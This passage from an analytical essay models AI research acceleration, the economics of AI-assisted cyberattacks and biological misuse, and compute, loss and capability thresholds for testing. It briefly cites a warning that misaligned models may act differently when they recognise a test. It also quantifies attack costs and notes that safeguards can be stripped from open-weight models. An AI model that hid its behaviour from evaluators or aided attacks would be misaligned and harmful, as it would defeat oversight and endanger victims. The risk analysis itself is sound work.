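If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is below 1, adding automated researchers can't raise research effort past a fixed limit. Progress could then accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as methods improved. In that case, a constant human staff would also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

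They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to salaries over the period, so a large shift towards compute would suggest that compute easily replaces researchers, which means a high σ. When they measured research compute in raw operations, they found a σ of 2.58. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and divided research compute by training compute to estimate how many a company could run. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that assumption, better methods do not let a company run more of these experiments, because they raise effective research compute and the effective size of the largest models by the same factor.

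The data are too weak to choose between these answers. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run, which makes the estimate near zero especially doubtful.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that more research might improve this. But a small experiment would miss a method that helps only at large scale. The condition r > 1 assumes that labour can replace compute. Erdil's low estimate for chess is a reason to doubt acceleration even if that assumption holds. Davidson's higher estimate relies on the same assumption, so a σ near zero would undermine the case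 for acceleration even if Davidson is right about r.

### What Anthropic's figures show

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, sorted them into 378 detailed categories, and had Claude rate how far each was automated.

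Claude's ratings of its own role may be wrong, and outsiders cannot check them because, as Tadepalli notes, Anthropic published only totals. The 26% also cannot be converted into a speed-up. Staff would get 35% more done if that work had once taken 26% of their time and now took none. But Anthropic weights tasks by the staff time they take, and by July its staff already had AI help, so a job that AI had cut from a week to an hour would get little weight.

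METR looked at the results of the research instead of the tasks. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

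METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that figure is right, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But METR thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic was scaling up reinforcement learning at the time, remains possible.

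Outsiders cannot judge the 80% figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

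Small differences in wording also affected what the public learned. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the research speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the report's private version.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in researchers' speed. Progress also comes from training compute, so methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Better methods depend on both researchers' labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Each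 researcher would have to do ten days' work in a day, which is a larger gain than hiring nine colleagues.

The tenfold figure depends on the assumed σ. At a σ of 0.5, even 1,000 times the labour would barely double research effort in the example above. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, compute and labour cannot be perfect complements, at least for now, because if they were, faster researchers would have made no difference.

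Anthropic staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey supported few conclusions because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely for an earlier model.

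None of these figures shows that acceleration is self-sustaining. Anthropic was still adding chips and staff, and a pace that doubles once and then stays constant is a one-time increase. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over the 14 points between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by 3.3, while a 15% gain would multiply it by 7.1. Their estimate relies on engineers' reported gains, so it has the same weakness as the surveys. They also think the gain per point has been increasing.

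They also warn that AI might improve rapidly at well-defined optimisation problems without improving as much at other work. METR's twofold estimate likewise covers only well-specified tasks. To find out whether the loop can sustain itself, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how fast their methods are improving, how they divide research spending between people and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

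## Dangerous capabilities as outputs: cyberattack and biological misuse

Faster AI research would also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. The harm from a model that helps someone break into a network, like the earnings from a model that helps a translator, can have diminishing or increasing returns to compute. But attackers have different costs and goals from customers, so harm can grow quickly even when useful work does not.

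### An equation for harm

Expected harm over a year can be written as

H = N·p·D − B

N is the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt succeeds if defenders do nothing new, D the average damage per success, and B the harm that new defences prevent. If those defences prevent a share q of the harm, this becomes

H = N·p·D·(1 − q)

Harm from misuse is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the damage per success. When quantities multiply, their elasticities add, so if 1% more compute raises each of these factors by 0.4%, harm rises by about 1.2%. Harm then has increasing returns to compute even though each factor has diminishing returns. If better models also help defenders cut the share of harm that gets through by 0.3%, harm rises by only about 0.9% and has diminishing returns.

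Scaling raises the number of attempts, N, by making them cheaper and by letting less skilled people make them. It raises the success rate, p, along roughly the same S-shaped curve as for single tasks. Damage per success grows when a model can reach richer targets or take more from each one. The factors also affect one another, since a higher success rate attracts more attackers and defenders spend more after a wave of attacks.

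### What an attacker needs

In the earlier break-even calculation, a customer needed an agent to succeed on 20% of three-hour tasks, mainly because someone had to check every result. A thief who pays k per attempt and gains G from a success breaks even when

p > k/G

A thief doesn't need to check the model's work, because the money either arrives or doesn't, and can abandon a failed attempt and try another target. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, therefore recommends measuring the expected cost per success. The company considers this measure most relevant to attackers with limited resources and many possible targets.

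Most of the damage from an attack falls on people other than the attacker. If an attack brings in a $50,000 ransom and costs a hospital $2 million in disruption, the attacker compares the cost of trying with the $50,000. Criminal revenue is therefore a poor estimate of harm, though it helps predict how many attempts criminals will make. It doesn't help predict attempts by people who want destruction for its own sake.

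Cryptocurrency theft offers unusually direct evidence on the costs and returns of AI cyberattacks. Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically, so researchers can price a flaw by simulating the theft. In 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, had GPT-5 examine 2,849 recently deployed contracts that had no known flaws. The runs cost $1.22 each on average and $3,476 in total. The model found two exploitable contracts, and the simulated thefts were worth $3,694 in total.

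The success rate was 0.070%, barely above the 0.066% needed to break even. That threshold is about 300 times lower than the customer's 20%. The profit was $109 per exploit, but there were only two successes, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01% to 0.25%. Because that range includes rates too low to break even, the experiment doesn't show that an attacker could rely on making a profit.

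But costs were falling quickly. Across four generations of Anthropic's Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%. If the cost of every run fell by as much, the total profit in the experiment would rise from $218 to about $2,660. Most of the spending went on contracts where the agent found nothing, so choosing targets better would also raise profit.

Cheaper attempts make smaller targets worth attacking. A 2025 paper by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, described in lucavauda's *Failure got cheap*, puts the value of an exploit at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding and building it. As that cost falls, the number of attacks may grow faster than the total damage. Suppose the number of targets worth at least a given amount doubles each time that amount is halved. Each halving of the cost of an attack then doubles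 the number of worthwhile targets but adds only as much money at risk as the previous halving.

### When a few successes dominate

Xiao and colleagues also tested ten models on 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. To limit any advantage of having read about a theft, they looked separately at contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Over one year, the share of these contracts that models could exploit rose from 2% to 56%, and the simulated revenue rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million.

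A rough elasticity follows if effective compute grew fifteenfold that year, as the usual trends imply:

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Elasticity with respect to effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts exploited | 28-fold | 1.2 |
| Revenue per successful exploit | 33-fold | 1.3 |
| Total revenue | 920-fold | 2.5 |

These are steeply increasing returns, but they depend heavily on which contracts were in the sample. Two contracts held 92% of the value. Claude Opus 4.5 took $3.7 million from 13 contracts, including $3.5 million from one. Without the two largest contracts, and assuming the first year's $5,000 came from neither, the elasticity of total revenue would be about 1.6. Much of the improvement also came from better tool use and error recovery, which the fifteenfold figure may not capture well.

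The largest of these thefts also shows why a success rate alone is not enough to measure damage. GPT-5 exploited the same flaw as Opus 4.5 but took only $1.12 million, because Opus went on to attack more of the affected contracts. Each run still counts as one success. Xiao and colleagues found almost no correlation across the benchmark between the complexity of a contract's code and the revenue from exploiting it. Revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held. A small improvement in capability can therefore cause far more damage than a large one if it lets a model exploit contracts that hold much more money.

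### What more tokens buy

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, studied AI hacking with Irregular in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. The paper reports that each doubling of an agent's token budget, which limits how much computation it may use, adds about the same number of percentage points to its success rate. AISI gives the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million.

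Under that rule, each doubling adds 5.4 points, and the elasticity of success with respect to tokens is 7.8% divided by the success rate. The elasticity therefore falls as the agent succeeds more often:

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Elasticity | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 1.6 | 40 million |
| 2.9 million | 7.8% | 1.0 | 37 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 0.4 | 57 million |
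| 50 million | 30% | 0.3 | 167 million |

AISI and Irregular found the same pattern on difficult challenges, where the cost per success fell at first as the budget grew, then rose. An attacker with thousands of targets would do best to give up early and move on. Someone who wants one particular target may have to pay for longer attempts, because repeating short ones doesn't always work. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the larger budget, a run still cost about $10 on average and never more than $60.

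AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives similar figures for time horizons. At the current frontier, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The elasticity is 0.65, so doubling the tokens makes the horizon about 57% longer. Another recent model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours, an elasticity of 0.60. The 14-hour figure is especially uncertain because the longest task in the collection, as AISI described it earlier in 2026, took a person 12 hours.

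*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months at a budget of 2.5 million tokens. With effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, this again gives an elasticity of 0.65. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then clearly exceeded the trend. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, and for models of the past year the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Applying that increase to the earlier estimate would raise the elasticity to about 1. Whether hacking ability seems to have diminishing or constant returns to compute therefore depends partly on the token budget used in testing.

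### Hardened networks and cheap models

In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that its designers had hardened against attack without planting a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $429, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

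At first, no tested budget was enough to produce a success. A success then cost $429, and the next model cut that cost by 61%. A forecast based on GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate would have had no trend to extrapolate. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but an attacker who pays $168 per attempt would hardly need a higher rate.

The network was easier to attack than many real ones. It had automated protection but no staff or AI system responding to the intrusion, some security features were off, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were disabled, so the results don't describe the public versions. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in a RAND report, *AI agents put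 offensive cyber within reach of novices*, that tests now need human defenders who can detect and counter the attack. Such tests cost much more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

Safeguards hold N down only while attackers lack an equally good model without them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and run it without monitoring. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. By the break-even formula, an attacker using DeepSeek could accept a success rate, or a prize, about 45 times smaller.

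### More attacks on familiar weaknesses

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The tools work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run at scale. But the NCSC said that the tools exploit no new weaknesses and give a typical attacker no new capability.

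In the harm equation, this is mainly growth in N. The NCSC had predicted that, by 2027, AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems without current security fixes. Volume alone can greatly increase an organisation's risk. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts a year give a 9.5% chance of at least one breach, and 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance. To keep the risk at 9.5% with 1,000 attempts, the organisation would have to reduce the chance per attempt to 0.01%.

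Ordinary security practice may often be able to stop these attacks. The NCSC says it would prevent nearly all those the agency has seen, and that current AI tools are noisy enough to detect easily, although later ones may be stealthier. Harm then depends on how many organisations neglect that practice. An exposed password that nobody would have noticed for years is much more dangerous when an automated search can find it in minutes. The NCSC published no count of attacks, so its finding can't be used to estimate an elasticity.

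### Biological misuse and hands-on skill

Someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as written knowledge. In *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives laboratory skill as an example of a bottleneck, an obstacle that stops novices however good their information is. It also describes tests of whether a model removes a single bottleneck, and broader simulations in which novices attempt a harmless version of the whole process with or without a model.

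Let p_w be the chance that a novice gets the written part of a project right and p_h the chance of succeeding at the hands-on part. If both are necessary and independent, the overall chance is p_w·p_h. These invented figures show how the two interact:

| | Hands-on success 1% | Hands-on success 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Written part 20% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Written part 90% | 0.9% | 45% |

If hands-on work succeeds 1% of the time, a large improvement in written help raises the overall chance of success by 0.7 percentage points, and even perfect help could not raise it above 1%. At 50%, the same improvement adds 35 points. As with the weak links in economic production, better written help may add little danger for years and then a great deal once laboratory work becomes easier.

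In studies with written tasks, the help people get from models has clearly increased over time. In OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* (2024), 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered planning questions using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks with newer models. Novices with a model were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9).

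The laboratory results were much weaker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a preregistered trial from June to August 2025. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models, then asked them to do harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble a demanding virology project. The researchers judging the results did not know who had used a model. Four of the 77 participants with a model completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

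The group with a model did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was on growing cells, where 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without one, though even this narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to settle the main question. The 95% interval for the ratio of the groups' completion rates is roughly 0.2 to 2.8, so models may have nearly tripled the success rate or greatly reduced it. Small gains on single tasks could also multiply. If a model made each of three consecutive tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be about 2.7 times as likely, and the trial cannot exclude an effect that large. Its clearest result is that about 94% of novices failed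 with or without a model, as one would expect if hands-on skill was the main obstacle.

Bengio and colleagues report that in the same year, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The trial doesn't show that the companies were wrong, because "could not rule out" is a deliberately cautious standard and the possible damage is very large. The models used in the trial are also well over a year old. GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index than OpenAI's o3, a leading model when the trial began. Only another trial with people doing lab work would show whether a gain of that size weakens the hands-on obstacle.

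### When attackers and defenders both improve

Defenders can use better models too, so harm need not keep rising with capability. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe concluded that in some kinds of conflict, including attacks through software flaws, increasing both sides' investment together favours attackers when investment is low and defenders once it is high enough.

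A simple version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has F flaws, attackers find a share a of them and defenders find and fix a share d. If the searches are independent, attackers can use

F·a·(1 − d)

flaws. When both sides search equally well, this rises until each finds half the flaws and then falls, because defenders have already fixed most of what the attackers discover. The last column below shows what happens if a fifth of the fixes never reach the users' machines.

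| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws out of 1,000, all fixes installed | Usable flaws, a fifth of fixes never installed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 92 |
| 30% | 210 | 228 |
| 50% | 250 | 300 |
| 80% | 160 | 288 |
| 99% | 10 | 206 |

With perfect patching, the advantage shifts almost completely to the defenders. If a fifth of the fixes are missing, it shifts only part of the way. If users never install half or more of the fixes, more searching for vulnerabilities by both sides always helps the attackers.

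Defenders are finding more flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project fixed more than a thousand in a single month and that large technology companies now fix hundreds in one update. In early November, officials had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Many of the attacks the NCSC described three weeks later fit the last column, because they used weaknesses that defenders already knew how to prevent.

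In the smart-contract experiment, Xiao and colleagues couldn't reach the developers of either vulnerable contract. A well-meaning outsider rescued the money in one. Four days after the model found the flaw in the other, a real thief drained about $1,000 from it.

Responding to intrusions may also benefit less from additional compute than attacking does. *Beyond Success Rate* compares agents on offensive challenges and on investigations of past attacks, and reports that success in the investigations depends more on disciplined use of tools and data than on a larger reasoning budget. Attackers can let an agent fail repeatedly, but a defender's agent can cause damage with a single mistake, such as wrongly shutting down a payment system. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* likewise warns that defenders can't use AI as attackers do. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs,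 expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defence is not yet mature.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument is less reassuring about pathogens. A software company can send a fix to every customer overnight, but a new vaccine must be developed, manufactured and delivered while the disease spreads. Defence against biological attack therefore depends more on preventing attempts and preparing years ahead.

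### Turning benchmark scores into expected harm

Recent risk models try to estimate the terms of the harm equation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the research group SaferAI, divides nine kinds of cyberattack into steps. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, estimate how a given score on two hacking benchmarks would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success at each step and the damage. A simulation then draws values from the estimated ranges thousands of times and multiplies them to produce a distribution of possible harm. In the results, AI increases risk in several ways, and the main cause differs between kinds of attack.

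*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. This increase means at least 1,200 additional expected deaths a year. With safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

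OpenAI's o3 had already reached that level on the test in 2025, the year of the laboratory trial. The forecast fivefold rise in risk lies well outside the trial's interval for novices' success, but the forecast also covers skilled attackers and people who would not have tried without a model's encouragement. The experts may have overestimated how well a written test predicts success in the laboratory, or expected N to grow more than p.

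Converting a benchmark score into p is also unreliable in cybersecurity. In AISI's illustration, the same model succeeds 5% or 30% of the time depending on its token budget, so a risk model that used the lower figure would understate harm sixfold. Hacking tests can also become too easy, as METR's tasks did. With a budget of only 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. Benchmarks without active defenders push the estimate too high. Benchmarks of a model's skill also don't measure how many people will use it to attack.

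Errors in the separate factors also multiply. If four factors are each uncertain by a factor of three in either direction and their errors are independent, the product is uncertain by a factor of about nine. If the errors all point the same way, perhaps because the same experts were too optimistic about every factor, the product could be off by a factor of 81. Even with independent errors, expected harm would be almost twice the median estimate if the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, because rare bad outcomes raise the average by more than good ones lower it. The gap between expected and median harm may be far wider for epidemics, where a single successful attack could outweigh every other attack in the model.

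## Using scaling curves to plan tests and limits

Estimates of expected harm are too uncertain for a developer to use in deciding when to pause a training run or how soon to test the next model. Companies and governments instead act on training compute, pretraining loss or the results of capability tests, which they can measure. A developer knows the training compute before a run starts, the loss during training, and most capabilities only afterwards. Later measurements require fewer assumptions about how compute leads to harm, but leave less time to respond.

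### Compute thresholds

Outsiders can check compute more easily than loss or capability, because a large run needs many chips and a lot of electricity. Lawmakers have mostly chosen compute for this reason.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked in January 2025 |
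| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In the EU, a model above the threshold counts as a systemic risk unless its provider can show otherwise, and the European Commission can also designate models below it. In California, a developer must publish a report on each new model above the threshold before releasing it.

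Better methods get more capability from the same number of operations, so a lawmaker who sets a fixed threshold can't assume it will keep marking about the same capability. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in late 2026 will produce about as much capability as a run of 10^25 FLOP would have in December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on that figure as their threshold. DeepMind used more than 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP to train Chinchilla in 2022, so a threshold lowered to match would cover many small developers.

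Leading models can already fall below the higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news article by 机器之心, reports a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. Many took far less, and some of the models below the threshold advanced the frontier. California's reporting duty does not cover these models unless later training pushed them over the threshold.

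Developers can also use compute to decide which models to test. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who skip dangerous-capability assessments for models below a chosen number of FLOP, except for specialised models such as those trained on biological sequences. The threshold needs a wide safety margin, because a dangerous model that falls below it would not be assessed.

### Loss and capability as triggers

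Loss reflects better pretraining methods and data as well as added compute. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase considers loss a much better basis for limits than compute because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum had already listed perplexity on scientific or technical text as an early indicator, since developers can track it throughout a run.

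Anyone who uses loss as a trigger assumes that models with equal loss will end up about equally capable. Reinforcement learning and longer answers break this assumption, as they did with GPT-4o and o3. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) also proves that low perplexity can accompany a wrong output. But the proof concerns particular sequences, and a limit would use an average over a long text, so the proof matters less here than the gains from reinforcement learning.

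Capability tests come closest to the harm itself, but the tester must still assume that the task resembles a real attack, that the model is performing at its best, and that it has enough tokens and suitable tools. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing models partly by arguing that the risk is below some upper bound. Once a model passes every available test, its scores no longer support such a bound. The essay suggests testing models on unsolved problems, which would restore some difficulty but provide little evidence about, for example, whether a novice could grow a virus.

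Timing is another weakness, because until recently outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some risks, because a misaligned model (one with aims its developer did not intend) could do damage while the company uses it internally. It also warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. A test schedule tied to public releases would have missed the last three models on Anthropic's loss chart. According to 机器之心, these models date from August, September and November 2026, and Anthropic had not released them.

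### Rules for retesting

The leading companies' early safety frameworks tied new tests to growth in effective compute:

| Framework | When to test again |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | After more than a twofold increase in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | After a sixfold increase, and after every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | After a fourfold increase in risk-relevant areas, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements |

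All three companies have since moved away from these multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 version calls for tests when a new system substantially advances the frontier or its conditions of use change significantly. Google's later versions call for regular evaluations without a fixed multiple, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy schedules risk reports every three to six months. The newer rules can cover gains that compute does not measure, but they leave more to each company's judgement. *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* similarly described OpenAI's first version as vague in several places and dependent on the company honouring its spirit.

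The Frontier Model Forum recommends earlier and more thorough testing when a company expects a large jump. Automated comparisons with older models take days, and checking whether a model removes a particular obstacle to an attack takes a few days to a couple of weeks. At the usual fifteenfold growth a year, effective compute rises by only about 11% in two weeks, so the tests are fast enough, but deciding how far apart to space them is harder.

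### How much can change between two tests

On the S-shaped curve introduced earlier, multiplying effective compute by m multiplies the odds of success by m^s. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5% of the time, or odds of 1 to 19, and the next model has four times the effective compute. If s is 1, the odds become 4 to 19, a success rate of about 17%. If s is 2, they become 16 to 19, or about 46%.

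Suppose the developer needs safeguards in place before the success rate reaches 20%, the action level. The last column shows how much effective compute can grow before a model with a 5% success rate reaches that level.

| Slope s | Success rate after a fourfold increase | Growth in compute before 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 13% | 8.5-fold |
| 1 | 17% | 4.8-fold |
| 2 | 46% | 2.2-fold |
| 3 | 77% | 1.7-fold |

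The 0.73 is a rough estimate from METR's data. A fourfold rule is just safe enough at a slope of 1, but at a slope of 2 the developer would discover at the next test that the model had passed the action level long before.

A developer can also choose the spacing first and work out how low the present success rate must be for the next model to stay below 20%:

| Growth in effective compute between tests | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
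|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 11% | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 4-fold | 5.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 6-fold | 4.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The wider the spacing, the more the answer depends on s. Low success rates also take many attempts to establish. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5.9%, a tester needs about 50 attempts with no successes. That rises to about 190 attempts for a limit of 1.5% and about 770 for 0.4%. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardened network cost $168, so 770 attempts at that price would cost about $130,000, which a leading company can easily afford. It would be harder to get that many attempts in a biological test with human novices, since the 2025 laboratory trial had only 153 participants.

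Estimating s is even harder. Suppose an earlier model succeeded once in 100 attempts, and a newer one with four times the effective compute succeeded five times in 100. The best estimate of s is 1.2, but the 95% interval runs from below zero to about 2.7. Even if the newer model's 5% success rate were exactly right, the forecast rate after another fourfold increase in compute would range from 3% to 70%. Results from more models and many related tasks would narrow the range. The Frontier Model Forum mentions tasks of graded difficulty and partial credit as ways to detect progress earlier, though a developer then has to assume that progress on the parts predicts success on the whole task.

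Several common mistakes use up the margin unnoticed. A developer who counts only raw compute may expect a fourfold increase from the next model when methods have also improved threefold, making the real increase in effective compute twelvefold. That raises the success rate from 5% to 39% if the slope s is 1, or to 88% if s is 2. Testing with too few tokens has a similar effect. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds 5% of the time on a small token budget and 30% on a large one, a difference equal to an eightfold increase in effective compute when s is 1.

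Testing on fixed dates works only while growth is steady. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, it grows about fourfold between tests six months apart. If it instead grows fifteenfold in those six months, a success rate of 5% at one test would rise to 44% at the next with s at 1, or 92% with s at 2. The sharp change that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's loss in early 2026 is a reason to add a trigger for testing that does not depend on the date.

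Safeguards also take time to build. If they take six months, the developer needs the warning one fourfold step earlier. This lowers the success rate that should trigger work on them to 1.5% if s = 1 and to 0.1% if s = 2. Rates that low are hard to measure on the full task, so a developer may have to start building safeguards before any model has completed the task.

The 20% action level is also only an example. It might suit an attack on one well-defended target, where a failed attempt alerts the defenders. It would be far too high for theft from thousands of smart contracts, where GPT-5 roughly broke even at a success rate of 0.07%.

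### The proposal for common limits

In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making models pursue the aims people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

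Pachocki made this more concrete in November. Developers would agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone. One such milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Further limits would follow. Pachocki also wants shared norms for testing models with losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 to be in place by the time anyone first uses such models.

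Sam Altman and Greg Brockman supported limits eight days later. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and would require proof of sufficient safeguards at each step. Their first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where to set this threshold, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

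Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed OpenAI's publication of its losses and called perplexity a natural measure to track and to set limits on. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, thought perplexity highly useful despite two obvious problems. It leaves out everything after pretraining, which Mowshowitz considers at least half the picture, and it is hard to compare between companies. Mowshowitz asked Anthropic to publish its own losses or explain what it would measure instead, and Kaplan did both four days later.

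### Does loss track what matters?

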